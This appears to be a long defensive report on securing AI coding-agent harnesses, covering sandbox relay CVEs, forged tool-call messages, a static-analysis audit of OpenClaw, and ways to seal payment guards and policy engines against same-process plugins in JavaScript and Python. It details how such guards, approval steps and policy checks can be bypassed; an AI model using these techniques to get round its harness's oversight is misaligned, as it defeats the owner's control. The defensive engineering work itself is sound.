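Vercel's software runs a coding agent in a sandbox and uses a relay to pass requests from the sandbox to some tools on the host machine. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* explains that the relay accepted a request from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script. Whoever starts a process can influence its command line, so the path doesn't prove which program is running. Untrusted code in the sandbox, such as a malicious software dependency, could use this to reach secrets or deployment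 tools. The flaw affected only Linux and has a severity score of 6.3. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026) describes the same weakness in Vercel's harness for another coding agent, OpenCode.

Vercel removed the command-line check. The relay now requires a short-lived, single-use authorisation for each call, which must match the tool name and input of a model event that Vercel's own bridge observed. AWS's fix is narrower, because it keeps one kind of forged message out of the event loop without changing how the loop identifies a genuine call.

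The difference matters for Strands, the open-source framework on which the AWS harness is built, according to Ingber and Ivgi. Its Python version has a comparable shortcut, which The Hacker News found still in the main branch on 5 August 2026. A proposal to remove the shortcut was opened in April, but the project closed it in June without merging it. According to Strands' documentation, cited by trackr.live, an agent treats its message history as trusted input. On this view, an application that lets outsiders add structured messages to the history is at fault, not the framework.

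That division of work is defensible, but every application then has to repeat the same check, and one that omits it has no protection. The shortcut may also be unnecessary for resuming a paused agent, because the code just above it restores a tool call that the agent stored before an interruption, without relying on whatever message comes last.

A harness can follow the same principle by keeping its own record of the calls it has received from the model:

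```
function record(tool, args):
    id = random_id()
    pending[id] = (tool, frozen_copy(args))
    return id

function release(id):
    tool, args = pending.remove(id)
    dispatch(tool, args)
```

The harness calls `record` only when it receives output from the model. Removing the entry means each authorisation works only once, and `release` fails if the identifier is unknown. When a person has to approve the payment, their reply needs only the identifier and "yes" or "no". The tool and arguments come from the record, so a forged reply can't replace them. The harness must still verify that the reply came from the owner, and anyone who can edit the conversation must not have access to `pending`. A plugin in the same process may be able to change `pending`.

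Some legitimate actions, such as the owner's typed payment command, don't start with the model. The harness can record that command separately as a user request, but it needs to establish the origin itself instead of inferring it from the form of the data.

### One action, two interpretations

In the cents example, the guard checked 80 and the bank received 8,000 because a plugin rewrote the amount in between. The same kind of mismatch can occur with unchanged data if the guard and the program that executes the action interpret the data differently.

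A method in AWS's Python software for AgentCore installs packages that the caller names. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), the method checked the names against an incomplete list of forbidden text and then built a command for `pip`, Python's package installer. Some text that passed this check could act as an option to `pip` and change what it does. In a later bulletin about the same method, AWS advises applications that can't upgrade to accept only names that follow the package index's strict naming rules. This check is better because the developer doesn't have to anticipate every string that `pip` or the shell might interpret in a special way.

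Checking only one part of a request can cause a similar problem. The HTTP tool for Strands lets an operator restrict a credential to a list of approved hostnames. But, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026), the model could also set the tool's proxy parameter, which sends the request through an intermediate server on its way to the named host. A check on the destination therefore has to cover both the hostname and the proxy.

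Strands Agents gives a simple example of a guard for a database tool that should only read data. The guard cancels the call if the query contains INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE or DROP. Because it searches for substrings, it would block a harmless query that reads a column called `last_updated`. It would also let through any operation that changes the database without using one of those four words. The example is meant to catch mistakes, and it would catch many. An owner who needs a firm guarantee can give the tool a database account without write permission, so that the database enforces the rule on the operation it has parsed.

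These cases are close to misjudgement, since the guard receives the same text as the other program. A longer list of forbidden words might fix the latest failure, but the guard and the program could still interpret the text differently. A more lasting fix is to parse the request once, check the parsed result, and build the action from the object that passed.

### A source-code audit of OpenClaw

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, looked for such weaknesses in OpenClaw's source code with a set of rules they call ClawAudit. They audited no other local agent. They worked from 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between January and May 2026. For 446 of these, they could recover the vulnerable JavaScript or TypeScript files from before the fix.

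They sorted the weaknesses into five categories: how the harness builds prompts, how it runs tools and skills, how it isolates them, how it communicates over networks, and how it decides who may do what. They then wrote 47 rules for Semgrep, which searches code for syntactic patterns, and 30 queries for CodeQL, which represents a program as a database and can follow some relationships between functions. They based the rules only on the 229 advisories from before April. After finishing the rules, they collected the other 217 and used them for one final test.

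On the test set, Semgrep's standard rules detected 21.7% of the advisories, and adding the new rules raised this to 66.8%. For CodeQL, the share rose from 13.8% to 75.1%. The new rules seem to capture recurring mistakes, not just the cases they were based on. However, the measure is generous, because a detection counts if the tool flags any line in a file that the later fix changed, even if that line is unrelated to the flaw.

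The results on current code were much weaker. The two tools scanned OpenClaw's June 2026 repository of 16,433 files and reported 3,473 and 3,756 findings in production code. One reviewer examined 25 findings from each tool and confirmed three from each, or 12% of the sample. Confirmation meant that the code matched the rule's pattern, not that anyone had demonstrated an attack. The sample covered many rules, and those with the most findings had no confirmed cases in the sample, so the share of all findings that are valid matches could be even lower.

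Permission failures were common among the published advisories:

| Weakness | Advisories | Detected by Semgrep with the new rules | Detected by CodeQL with the new queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation bypass (CWE-863) | 77 | 58.4% | 80.5% |
| Missing authorisation (CWE-285) | 18 | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Missing authorisation (CWE-862) | 10 | 50% | 40% |
| Missing authentication (CWE-306) | 10 | 80% | 100% |
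| Check and use at different times (CWE-367) | 10 | 90% | 90% |

The codes come from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software faults that has more than one entry for missing authorisation. The last row covers cases where something can change between the check and the action. For example, after a harness approves a file path, another program could replace the file with a link to a different one before the harness opens it.

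Zhang and colleagues also describe permission checks that run too late, such as a skill loader that runs a skill's setup code before it consults the permission gate. They don't count these cases separately, so the audit doesn't show how common they are. None of the rules behind the six confirmed findings looks for a late check. Of the two that concern permissions, one looks for authorisation functions that allow a request by default and the other for sandbox settings that are off by default.

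### One function for every effect

All of these route failures become easier to prevent if each kind of effect goes through one narrow function, with the check inside it. For payments, this function should be the only code that can call `bank.transfer`:

```
function transfer(recipient, amount):
    request = frozen(recipient, amount)
    if check(request) != ALLOW: raise Denied
    return bank.transfer(request.recipient, request.amount)
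```

When the check is inside `transfer`, the model's tool calls, the owner's typed commands, retries and resumed sessions all go through the same check. If each caller had to run the check before calling `transfer`, a developer could add a new caller and forget to include it. The check also runs immediately before the transfer, so another component has little opportunity to change the request in between.

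The check has to run close to the action's effect, because checking at a single tool dispatcher isn't always enough. If the bill-splitting tool calls the bank from its own code, the dispatcher checks only the call to `split_bill`. If the tool has to use `transfer` instead, each share of the bill goes through the check as a payment.

The function should also accept only a narrow set of inputs. If it takes just a recipient and an amount, the check has little to interpret. If every action goes through a function that accepts any shell command, the harness still has only one route, but the check has to determine what an arbitrary command will do.

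Developers can test the rule by sending the same payment along every registered route to a fake bank, with a guard that denies everything:

```
for route in harness.routes():
    bank = FakeBank()
    guard = DenyAll()
    route.send("Ada", 40, bank, guard)
    assert guard.received == [("Ada", 40)]
    assert bank.transfers == []
```

The test needs both assertions, because checking only the bank would pass a route that crashed before reaching the guard, and checking only the guard would pass a route that paid before calling it. Repeating the test with a guard that allows the payment would expose the mismatch between 80 and 8,000, since the test could then compare what the guard and the fake bank received.

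The list of routes should come from the harness's registry, because people can forget to add a new route to a handwritten list. The test should fail if the suite cannot exercise a registered route. The owner's actual policy needs its own test, since a guard with no policy loaded may receive every call and allow them all.

For a system already in use, trackr.live suggests searching the logs for tool executions with no earlier model event in the same turn. This could reveal a route that the tests missed, but only after the action has happened. Matching each execution to its own authorisation works better than looking for any earlier model event, because one genuine call at the start of a turn could otherwise hide a forged one later. With either method, if the log is missing a model event, a genuine call can look forged.

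### What static analysis can establish

Static analysis examines a program without running it. If the complete source is available and functions call each other directly, a tool can list every caller of `bank.transfer` and report any outside the guarded function. It can also determine whether the check comes before the payment on every path through the code. A developer can run this analysis after each change, and it covers rarely used branches that tests might miss.

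ClawAudit's rules establish less than this. Many of them flag a function that performs a risky operation and contains no call with the name of a known guard. A function would therefore pass such a rule even if it called the guard after the operation or used it to check a different value. The rules also raise false alarms when developers have moved a sound check into a helper function that the tool doesn't recognise. CodeQL can recognise some of these helpers, and Zhang and colleagues say this is why it detected more of the authorisation flaws.

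Some mistakes leave no pattern to find. For example, code with an incomplete list of forbidden commands looks the same as code with a complete one. With the new rules, the two tools detected only 37.5% and 50% of these flaws. More general methods trace data from an untrusted source to a dangerous operation, but they can be too slow for a program this size. On OpenClaw's repository, 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard security queries each failed to finish within four hours.

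Plugins make static analysis harder because the names of their tools and handlers may not be known until the harness starts. A static analyzer may not be able to determine which function `tools[name].run(args)` will call, and the plugin's code may not be in the repository. Analysis of the harness can still show that its own dispatcher always runs the check before looking up a tool, but not that a plugin loaded later will use that dispatcher.

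The harness can close part of this gap when plugins register. It can accept only a description of the tool and a handler, keep the handler private, and create the route itself, so every registered route starts at the guarded function. Rerunning the route test with fake services after all plugins have loaded would then cover the routes registered in the owner's actual setup. But a currency plugin that opens its own connection to the bank doesn't register that connection as a route, so the test will miss it. Scanning the plugin's source might reveal the connection, unless the plugin builds or downloads the relevant code at runtime.

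## Sealing a wrapper against code in the same process

Suppose the harness has only one function that can reach the bank, `limit` guards that function, and every registered route leads to the guarded version. A plugin in the same process can still attack the guard, for instance by obtaining the function inside `limit` or by raising the cap of 100. In JavaScript, a developer can close most of these openings with a few dozen lines of code, but the same steps protect much less in Python. These steps don't stop a plugin in either language from contacting the bank without calling any tool.

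Here is a plausible first version of the guard in TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript. It checks the amount and whether the recipient is on a list of approved payees.

```
class Limit {
  constructor(private original, private policy) {}
  run(recipient, amount) {
    if (amount > this.policy.max) throw new Error("denied");
    if (!this.policy.payees.includes(recipient)) throw new Error("denied");
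    return this.original(recipient, amount);
  }
}

const policy = { max: 100, payees: ["Ada", "Grace"] };
tools.pay = new Limit(pay, policy);
```

### Hiding the original function

The guard stores the unguarded `pay` function in a field called `original`. Any code that can reach the guard can read that field and call the function without running the check.

The `private` keyword doesn't prevent this, because only the TypeScript compiler enforces it. The compiler rejects outside code that uses the field, then drops the keyword when it translates the program into JavaScript. At run time `original` is an ordinary property, and a plugin loaded as JavaScript never goes through the harness's compiler. The open-source coding agent whose wrapper class appeared earlier stores its tool in a `private` field, which helps its programmers avoid mistakes but isn't a security boundary.

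JavaScript has two alternatives that the engine enforces. The first is a field whose name begins with `#`, which only code inside the class body can use. The second is a closure, a function that retains the local variables of the function that created it. The `limit` function at the start of this report was a closure, and outside code can't access its variable `original` by name. Van Cutsem explains in *Designing Least Authority JavaScript Apps* that this works because JavaScript is memory-safe, so code can't forge a reference to an object, and because its scoping rules let code hide a reference in a private local variable.

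The closure hides only its own copy of the reference to `pay`. If the module that defines `pay` also exports it, or the harness passes the bare tool to every hook as part of an event, a plugin can call `pay` directly and skip `limit`. The developer therefore has to find every other place that holds `pay`. Node.js also has a debugging interface that can inspect a closure's variables, so plugins must not have access to that interface.

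### Locking the registry

A plugin doesn't need `original` if it can assign its own function to `tools.pay`. The dispatcher would then call the plugin's function instead of `limit`.

Calling `Object.freeze(tools)` after start-up prevents anyone from changing, adding or deleting entries. But if the dispatcher looks up `harness.tools` for each call, a plugin can leave the frozen table alone and make `harness.tools` refer to a new one. Freezing also fails for a `Map`, a common JavaScript type for lookup tables, because a map doesn't store its entries as properties. A sturdier registry keeps the map in a closure and gives other code only a few functions:

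```
function makeRegistry() {
  const table = new Map();
  let open = true;
  return Object.freeze({
    register(name, tool) {
      if (!open || table.has(name)) throw new Error("refused");
      table.set(name, tool);
    },
    run(name, args) { return table.get(name)(...args); },
    lock() { open = false; }
  });
}
```

After `lock()`, no code can register anything, which is inconvenient for harnesses that let plugins add tools during a session. Since `register` already rejects a name that is in use, such a harness could leave the registry open for new tools without letting a plugin replace the entry for `pay`. It would still have to reject new tools that reach the bank by another route.

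The list of registered guards needs the same lock. Otherwise a plugin could empty it and leave the wrapper itself intact.

### Freezing the policy

The guard reads its limit from `policy.max`. If the harness gives plugins the same configuration object, a plugin can set `max` to a million. `limit` would still check every payment, but against the plugin's number.

`Object.freeze(policy)` protects `max` but is shallow, so a plugin could still add a name to the list in `policy.payees`. Deep freezing follows every property to the objects below it:

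```
function deepFreeze(value, seen = new Set()) {
  if (Object(value) !== value || seen.has(value)) return value;
  seen.add(value);
  Object.freeze(value);
  for (const key of Reflect.ownKeys(value)) deepFreeze(value[key], seen);
  return value;
}
```

The set `seen` keeps the function from looping forever when two objects refer to each other. Objects that are already frozen still need to be checked, because they can contain lists that aren't frozen. Maps and sets can still be changed after they are frozen, so the policy should consist of plain objects, lists, strings and numbers.

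Freezing the policy also prevents the owner from raising the limit during a session. The harness can require a restart to change it, or it can keep the current policy in a closure and give the function that replaces it only to the owner's settings screen. With the second option, the developer must also protect the settings screen.

### Saving the built-in functions

Freezing the policy doesn't protect the payee check, `policy.payees.includes(recipient)`. The array inherits `includes` from `Array.prototype`, which all arrays in the program share, so a plugin can replace the method there with one that always returns true.

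Google Caja's *Global Object Poisoning*, a page from a project for running untrusted JavaScript inside a web application, describes how a plugin that redefines a method can also steal or replace the fields of the application's own object, because the method runs in that object's context and receives a reference to it. In the registry above, `table.get(name)` passes the hidden map to whatever function is currently installed as `Map.prototype.get`. A plugin that replaced this function could edit the map directly, so one unprotected call would undo both the closure and the lock. According to Google Caja, removing the global names `Array` and `Object` isn't enough, because the syntax for writing a list or an object refers to them implicitly.

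The same thing can happen to any mutable object that several parties share. In *Remaining Hazards and Mitigating Patterns of Secure Mashups in EcmaScript 5*, Miller gives an example in which Alice passes a counter to Bob. Bob replaces the counter's `decr` method with his own function, so when Alice later tries to count down, she calls Bob's function.

One repair is for the guard to save the functions it needs while they are still genuine:

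```
const apply = Reflect.apply;
const includes = Array.prototype.includes;

apply(includes, policy.payees, [recipient])
```

The last line runs the saved function on the list without looking anything up on a shared object. The more familiar form, `includes.call(policy.payees, recipient)`, would look up `call` on `Function.prototype`, which a plugin can also change. The spread syntax (`...`) in the registry's `run` function also implicitly fetches a method from `Array.prototype` to step through the arguments.

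Few programmers can write every line this way without making a mistake. The other fix is to freeze the built-in objects for the whole program, which is part of what Hardened JavaScript does.

### Copying the arguments

Suppose a plugin calls the payment tool from its own code and passes an object as the amount. JavaScript converts an object to a number by calling its `valueOf` method, which can return 90 when `limit` makes its comparison and 8,000 when the bank's library builds the request. The bank would then execute a different payment from the one the guard approved, as in the earlier cents example. The model can't cause this by itself, because its tool calls arrive as text and the harness parses them into plain data.

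For `pay`, the guard can require a number and a string, since these can't change. If a tool takes an object, the guard needs a frozen copy like the dispatcher's, made by reading each field only once. The copy matters most when a call is waiting for the owner's approval, because other code has minutes to alter the original.

In JavaScript, a guard that denies amounts above 100 lets through NaN ("not a number"), the special value for failed calculations, because `NaN > 100` is false. It is safer to state which amounts are allowed and deny the rest.

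### Loading the guard first

If a plugin runs before the guard saves its copy of `includes`, the plugin may already have replaced the function, and the guard would then save the plugin's version. The plugin may also have kept a reference to the unguarded `pay`, which sealing the wrapper later cannot revoke.

The harness should therefore load the guard, lock everything, and only then load plugins. This is easy to get wrong in JavaScript, because the engine runs a file's imports before the file itself. If the guard imports a logging package, that package and its dependencies will run before the guard has saved anything. The guard should import no third-party code, and the harness should import the guard first.

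With these changes, the guard looks like this:

```
// The harness runs this file before it loads any plugin.
const apply = Reflect.apply;
const includes = Array.prototype.includes;
const policy = deepFreeze({ max: 100, payees: ["Ada", "Grace"] });

function limit(original) {
  return Object.freeze(function (recipient, amount) {
    const ok = typeof recipient === "string"
      && typeof amount === "number"
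      && amount > 0 && amount <= policy.max
      && apply(includes, policy.payees, [recipient]);
    if (!ok) throw new Error("denied");
    return original(recipient, amount);
  });
}
```

The code that runs after the guard is now the weaker part. `original` turns the payment into text and sends it over the network, probably with `JSON.stringify` and a shared network function. If a plugin has replaced either of these, the guard can approve a payment of 80 euros to Ada while the bank receives a request for 8,000. The bank credential probably passes through the same functions. Everything between the check and the network connection therefore needs the same protection, including an HTTP library whose developers had no reason to defend it against other code in the same program.

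### Self-protecting JavaScript

Web developers had this problem long before agent harnesses did, because a page that loads another company's advertisement or library runs that code alongside its own. Phung, Sands and Chudnov (2009), in *Lightweight Self-Protecting JavaScript*, proposed that the page wrap the browser's built-in functions in policy checks. Their method didn't require modifying the browser, or parsing or rewriting the other company's code. In the technical report on the same work, Phung and colleagues also modeled the method abstractly and showed that it could soundly enforce security automata. These are policies that a simple state machine can enforce by tracking a program's actions and stopping it before a forbidden one, such as sending a message after reading a cookie.

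Magazinius, Phung and Sands (2012), in *Safe Wrappers and Sane Policies for Self Protecting JavaScript*, reported that the implementation had a range of vulnerabilities and that its policies were restrictive and easy to get wrong. Two of the three had worked on the original design. They offered a systematic way to avoid the vulnerabilities and made it easier to write what they called declarative policies, which an attacker's code cannot affect through side effects. In the payment guard, this would prevent an attacker's `valueOf` method from running in the middle of the check. The soundness result did not cover such problems because it applied to the abstract model, not to all of JavaScript as browsers run it.

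*CONSCRIPT* (Meyerovich and Livshits, 2010) describes flaws of this kind in Phung and colleagues' published policy for preventing a page from creating embedded frames. The policy wrapped `createElement`, but an attacker could delete the property that held the wrapper or reach the original function by another name.

Such names are hard to enumerate. For example, `window.eval` and `window.parent.eval` can refer to the same function, but a wrapper installed under one name doesn't affect the other. Meyerovich and Livshits therefore modified the JavaScript engine of Internet Explorer 8. In their system, ConScript, the engine stores a pointer to the check inside the function object, so the check runs no matter which name the caller used. For functions that belong to the browser rather than the JavaScript engine, ConScript keeps a table that links each function to its check.

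If a harness could attach `limit` to `pay` in this way, leftover references would no longer matter, because calling any of them would trigger the check. But the guard has to call `pay` for the payments it allows, and that call would trigger the guard again, in an endless loop. ConScript solves this with a bit that turns the check off for one call. The engine sets the bit whenever a check starts, on the assumption that the check will go on to call the original. A policy that denies the call has to turn the check back on explicitly, or the next call will go through unchecked.

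#### Four attacks on a short policy

Attaching the check to the function doesn't protect the logic inside the check. Meyerovich and Livshits show this with a policy of a few lines that lets a page send messages only to approved sites. The approved addresses are properties of an object, where the policy looks up each destination.

An attacker can pass a destination that converts to an approved address when the policy checks it and to a different one when the browser sends the message. This is the `valueOf` problem with text instead of numbers. The policy also invokes the original function through `call`. If the attacker has replaced `call`, the replacement runs while the check is off and can send a message anywhere.

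The other two attacks exploit inheritance. When an object lacks a property, JavaScript looks for it on `Object.prototype`, so an attacker can add an address there and the lookup will find it. If the attacker instead defines a property there that runs a function when read, the function receives the list of approved addresses and can edit it.

ConScript fixes each of these. One new function converts the destination to plain text once, and another invokes a function without looking up `call`. The policy also accepts only addresses that are properties of the list itself. Meyerovich and Livshits also removed some features from the engine, including one that let a function inspect and change its caller's arguments. A policy that called any outside helper could expose its own variables through that feature.

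They also wrote a type checker that examines policies before use. It checks that a policy's private objects never reach the page's other code, and that any function the policy calls was already known when the policy loaded. The checker caught errors in published policies and in a few of their own. They did not formally prove that it catches everything, because no formal description of JavaScript was both complete enough and practical to work with.

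Like the payment guard, ConScript depends on loading order, so trusted policies load before third-party scripts. But a policy for a jQuery function can't load first, because the function doesn't exist until jQuery has loaded. Meyerovich and Livshits require such a library to do nothing but declare its functions while it loads, and suggest checking this with static analysis or by observing the library at run time. A guard for a tool that comes from a plugin would need a similar rule.

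#### What the checks cost

Meyerovich and Livshits measured the slowdown from the mechanism alone by attaching checks that only pass each call on. They ran seven small functions 10,000 times each and compared the time with unguarded calls. On average, calls took 3.42 times as long with ordinary wrappers and 1.24 times as long with ConScript.

They also tested ConScript policies on large web applications. The slowdown was about 1% or less for most of them. It averaged 7% on Google Maps, but the timings varied so much that the difference wasn't statistically significant. The developers of an earlier system that rewrites a page's code had reported slowdowns of 30% to 73%. This comparison favors ConScript because the test policies forbade functions that the applications hadn't used during a training run, so the checks took a moment to install and then almost never ran. A separate test on Microsoft's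 Live Desktop is more informative because opening a folder triggered 42 calls to functions with checks. The average slowdown was 0.9%, which was below the experimental error of 3.5%.

Speed would hardly matter for a payment tool that waits for a bank to respond. The changes to the engine were also small, at 969 lines. But a harness developer would have to maintain a private version of the engine and reapply the changes with each update.

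### Why the same steps protect less in Python

Python programmers usually write a wrapper with the help of `functools.wraps`, which copies the original function's name and documentation to the wrapper:

```
def limit(original):
    @functools.wraps(original)
    def guarded(recipient, amount):
        if amount > 100: raise Denied
        return original(recipient, amount)
    return guarded
```

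The helper also gives the wrapper a documented attribute, `__wrapped__`, which refers to the original function. Debuggers and documentation tools need it to inspect that function, and Python's manual says it can also be used to bypass a wrapper that caches results. If the wrapper is a guard, any code that has the wrapper can use the attribute to get the unguarded `pay`.

A developer can leave out `functools.wraps` or delete the `__wrapped__` attribute, but the variable `original` is still in the closure, and Python lets code read closure variables through the function object. Recent versions also let code change them. A plugin can also replace a function's compiled code without replacing the function object, so a locked registry would still contain the correct object, but calling it would run the plugin's code.

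Python is deliberately this open so that programmers can examine and repair almost anything in a running program, but this means that only convention keeps state private. The table compares how well each step seals the wrapper in the two languages, assuming that plugins can't use debuggers or native code.

| Step | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the original function | A closure or `#` field hides it | Other code can read closure variables |
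| Lock the registry | A closure can protect the table and the lock | Other code can reach both through the registry's functions |
| Freeze the policy | Deep freezing covers plain objects and lists | Strings and tuples can't change, but a variable can be made to refer to new ones |
| Save the built-in functions | Necessary even for searching a list | Code can't replace the methods of built-in lists, but can replace functions such as `len` |
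| Copy the arguments | Works for plain data | Works for plain data if the guard checks exact types |
| Load the guard first | Protects saved references | Later code can still change what the guard saved |

Python's built-in list type doesn't accept new methods from Python code, so a plugin can't take over the search for an approved payee as easily as it can in JavaScript. This helps little if the plugin can change which list the guard searches.

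*PEP 795*, a Python Enhancement Proposal, would add deep immutability to the language. Python's developers rejected a much older proposal with the same aim, PEP 351, which would have created frozen copies of objects. Deep immutability would protect a Python policy roughly as well as deep freezing protects one in JavaScript. A guard would still need a way to keep other code from replacing the frozen policy with another.

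### Audit hooks in Python

Audit hooks, which *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) introduced, are one Python feature that ordinary code can't simply switch off. An audit hook is a function that the Python runtime calls when a program performs certain sensitive operations, such as importing a module, compiling code from text, opening a file or connecting to a network address. The hook receives the event's name and arguments, and it can log the event, raise an error to stop the operation, or end the process.

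The hooks follow an append-only rule, which also suits a list of guards. Code can add a hook, which triggers an event that the existing hooks receive, but no function removes or replaces one. Any hook can stop an operation, and no hook can authorise an operation that another has stopped, so a new hook can only make the result stricter, as with the strictest-verdict rule for guards. A companion feature, which lets a program verify source files before Python runs them, uses a set-once rule instead, so a second attempt to install a handler fails. That rule would suit a payment policy that should have exactly one author.

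Dower also considered putting the audit functions in a separate module. Python finds modules by searching a list of folders and records them in a table, so an attacker could have put a fake module where Python would find it first. Every part of the runtime would then have reported its events to the fake. Dower instead put the functions in `sys`, a core module that is much harder to imitate. A Python guard could be replaced the same way if the harness imports it by name each time it needs it.

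For the payment assistant, audit hooks could detect some things that `limit` can't. Replacing a function's compiled code raises an event, and so does opening a connection. If the currency plugin opens its own connection to the bank, the event includes the address, and a hook could block the connection. But the hook would have to distinguish that connection from the one `pay` makes, and the event doesn't identify the plugin responsible. Many forms of tampering raise no event. Dower notes that assignments to the table of loaded modules are not audited. That table is a Python dictionary, and the harness's table of tools probably is too, so assignments to it would probably not be audited either.

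A plugin may be able to disable a hook even if it can't remove it. If the hook is written in Python and checks a list of forbidden addresses, for example, the plugin can empty the list. Security-sensitive hooks should therefore be written in C, and the program should install them before the Python runtime starts. Even then, a plugin can disable them using a module such as `ctypes`, which lets Python code write to arbitrary memory, so the developer has to remove such modules or monitor their use closely.

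Dower states that audit hooks are not a sandbox. Developers have often tried to build a sandbox for Python, and each attempt failed for much the same reason. A sandbox must deny untrusted code certain functions that the rest of Python needs. For example, Python can't import ordinary modules without the ability to compile text into code, and if that ability remains anywhere, untrusted code has too many indirect ways to reach it. Dower argued that blocking an intruder usually leads them to a method that is harder to notice, and so preferred detection to early prevention. In a 2019 talk, *Auditing Hooks and Security Transparency for Python*, Dower and Heimes called the hooks "one piece of a complete security solution".

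The Python developer Victor Stinner, posting as vstinner (2021), reported that the organisers of a hacking contest had used audit hooks as a sandbox in a challenge, and that Python's security team then received several reports of ways around them. Stinner attributed this to a misunderstanding, since PEP 578 explicitly excludes that use. The reports are a reason not to build a plugin guard from audit hooks alone, though they are little evidence of how well the hooks detect intrusions, which is their purpose.

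With support for the hooks added but no hook installed, most of the programs in Python's benchmark suite ran between 1.05 times faster and 1.05 times slower than before, a difference Dower considered negligible.

### Read-only memory

The language runtime enforces all of these seals. The processor can enforce a stronger kind by blocking writes to any page of memory that the operating system has marked read-only, regardless of which function attempts the write or how it obtained the address.

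The Linux kernel uses this to protect itself. It has to fill in some of its tables while it starts, so they can't be constants, but nothing should change them afterwards. Developers mark these variables `__ro_after_init`, and the kernel makes their pages read-only at the end of start-up. They include the tables of checks that Linux security modules install, which are much like the list of guards that a harness would lock.

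This protects the kernel well against a bug that lets an attacker write to an address of their choice. It protects less well against a malicious kernel module, which runs with the kernel's full privileges and can make the pages writable again. A kernel module is in much the same position as a plugin, and the seal again works better against faulty code than hostile code.

A program can make its memory pages read-only, but any code in the process can use a system call to make them writable again. Linux 6.10, released in 2024, added the `mseal` system call, which can prevent this. Once a program seals a range of memory, the kernel blocks any attempt to change its permissions, unmap it or replace it for as long as the program runs. Because `mseal` locks the existing permissions, the program has to make the range read-only first. Some kernel debugging interfaces can still write to read-only memory,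 so the program's owner has to restrict those separately.

A harness could in principle store the limit of 100 on a sealed page, but `mseal` works poorly with objects in high-level languages. Python stores a usage count inside most objects and updates it whenever code uses them, so an ordinary object on a read-only page would soon crash the program. JavaScript engines move objects in memory. The developer would need a small library in a language such as C to hold the limit and make the comparison.

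That library would be hard to alter, but in a JavaScript or Python harness, its caller is an ordinary object in writable memory. A plugin that can replace the caller can skip the limit check without modifying the sealed page, even though `mseal` keeps the limit at 100.

### A policy engine inside the process

Most harness developers are more likely to install a ready-made policy engine than to modify a JavaScript engine or write a native library. One such policy engine is the open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft (2026) announced in April. It has adapters for several agent frameworks and can be added with one installation command and a few lines of configuration.

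The toolkit plugs into the middleware of Microsoft Agent Framework and evaluates every tool call, resource access and message between agents before it takes effect. According to Microsoft, a check takes less than 0.1 milliseconds and requires "no sidecars, no proxies", so it involves no second process. The toolkit is fast and easy to install because it runs inside the agent's own process, but this also lets other code in that process inspect the engine's Python objects with the same introspection that exposes `original` in the payment guard.

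A Python policy engine can still benefit from freezing its rules after start-up and logging attempts to change them. If a plugin calls the engine's method for adding a rule, the engine can refuse and record the attempt, so the owner learns that a plugin is misbehaving. This should stop most careless plugins and many buggy ones, because they tend to use the engine's methods. But a malicious plugin can change the underlying object directly, in which case the method never runs and nothing is logged. If the log is also an object in the same process, the plugin can edit it too.

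Testing the engine more thoroughly wouldn't change this. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, an independent summary of the project, counts 992 tests of whether the toolkit follows its specifications, including 68 for the policy engine. These tests can show that the engine returns the right verdict when its code and rules are intact, but they don't fail when a plugin changes the rules afterwards.

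According to the same summary, the toolkit enforces its rules in Python middleware, not in the operating-system kernel, and its documentation recommends running agents in separate containers, which isolate groups of processes from each other. A container can keep a compromised agent away from other agents and from files outside it, but it doesn't separate the currency plugin from `limit` if both run in the same process.

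## Confining plugins inside a shared process

Even a perfectly sealed `limit` controls only the payments that go through it. The currency plugin can still use its ambient authority to contact the bank directly, and any native code it includes can search the process's memory for the bank credential. The harness therefore has to restrict what the plugin can do.

### Object capabilities

A currency converter plugin needs exchange rates but not the network, the file system or the table of tools. In an ordinary JavaScript program it can reach all three anyway, because any module can use global names such as `fetch` or import the file-system library.

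In an object-capability system, code can use a resource only if it holds a reference to an object that provides it. Powerful objects have no global names, and code can't turn a number or text into a reference. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) developed this into a framework that lets separately written programs cooperate while limiting the harm they can do to each other. An object can hold a reference only if it had it from the start, got it by creating another object, received it from its own creator, or received it later from an object that already held it. If nothing the plugin can reach ever passes it `pay`, the plugin can't call `pay`, whatever its code contains. The owner can therefore work out what the plugin can do from what the harness gives it, without reading the plugin's code.

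An old objection was that nobody could take a capability back after handing it out. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, replied to analyses that had supposedly proved capability systems unable to enforce revocation or confinement. Those analyses considered only who held which references and ignored what the objects did when called. An object in the middle can simply stop forwarding:

```
function revocable(target) {
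  let live = target;
  return {
    use: (...args) => live(...args),
    revoke: () => { live = null; }
  };
}
```

The harness gives `use` to the plugin and keeps `revoke`. After revocation the plugin still holds its reference, but every call fails.

### Membranes

This forwarder is enough for a function that returns a number. If the function returns an object, the plugin gets a direct reference to that object, and `revoke` has no effect on it.

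A membrane solves this by wrapping everything that crosses between the harness and the plugin. If the plugin calls a wrapped function that returns an object, the membrane wraps that object too. It also wraps objects that the plugin passes to the harness, and it unwraps any object that returns to the side it came from. Yang (2013) points out that unwrapping skips the security checks, which is acceptable only because the code receiving the object is on the object's own side. The harness can revoke the whole membrane at once, including access to objects it passed to the plugin hours earlier.

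Membranes can be built in JavaScript with proxies, which are objects that run a handler whenever other code reads, writes or calls them. Proxies conflict with frozen objects because a program can rely on a frozen property always having the same value, while a membrane has to return a wrapper instead. *Trustworthy Proxies* (Van Cutsem and Miller, 2013) studies how a language can have both proxies and such guarantees. The JavaScript engine compares the handler's result with the object behind the proxy and raises an error if they contradict each other. A membrane can pass this check by putting a dummy object behind the proxy and storing the wrapped values there.

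Forgetting the dummy is a bug, but it doesn't leak the unwrapped object. In a 2012 mailing-list discussion, *Membranes, unmediated access to objects through Object.getPrototypeOf*, Van Cutsem explained that a naive membrane would fail the engine's check before the object got out, and a test produced the expected error.

### Hardened JavaScript, step by step

Hardened JavaScript, a proposed addition to the standard, turns JavaScript into something close to a capability language. *SES*, the documentation for a library that provides Hardened JavaScript in existing engines, lists Agoric and the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask as using the library to sandbox third-party plugins or smart contracts.

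The harness first calls `lockdown()`, which freezes the built-in objects for the whole program. No plugin can then replace the list search that `limit` uses. The harness keeps its own `fetch` and file access, because `lockdown` doesn't remove powerful objects from the initial global scope.

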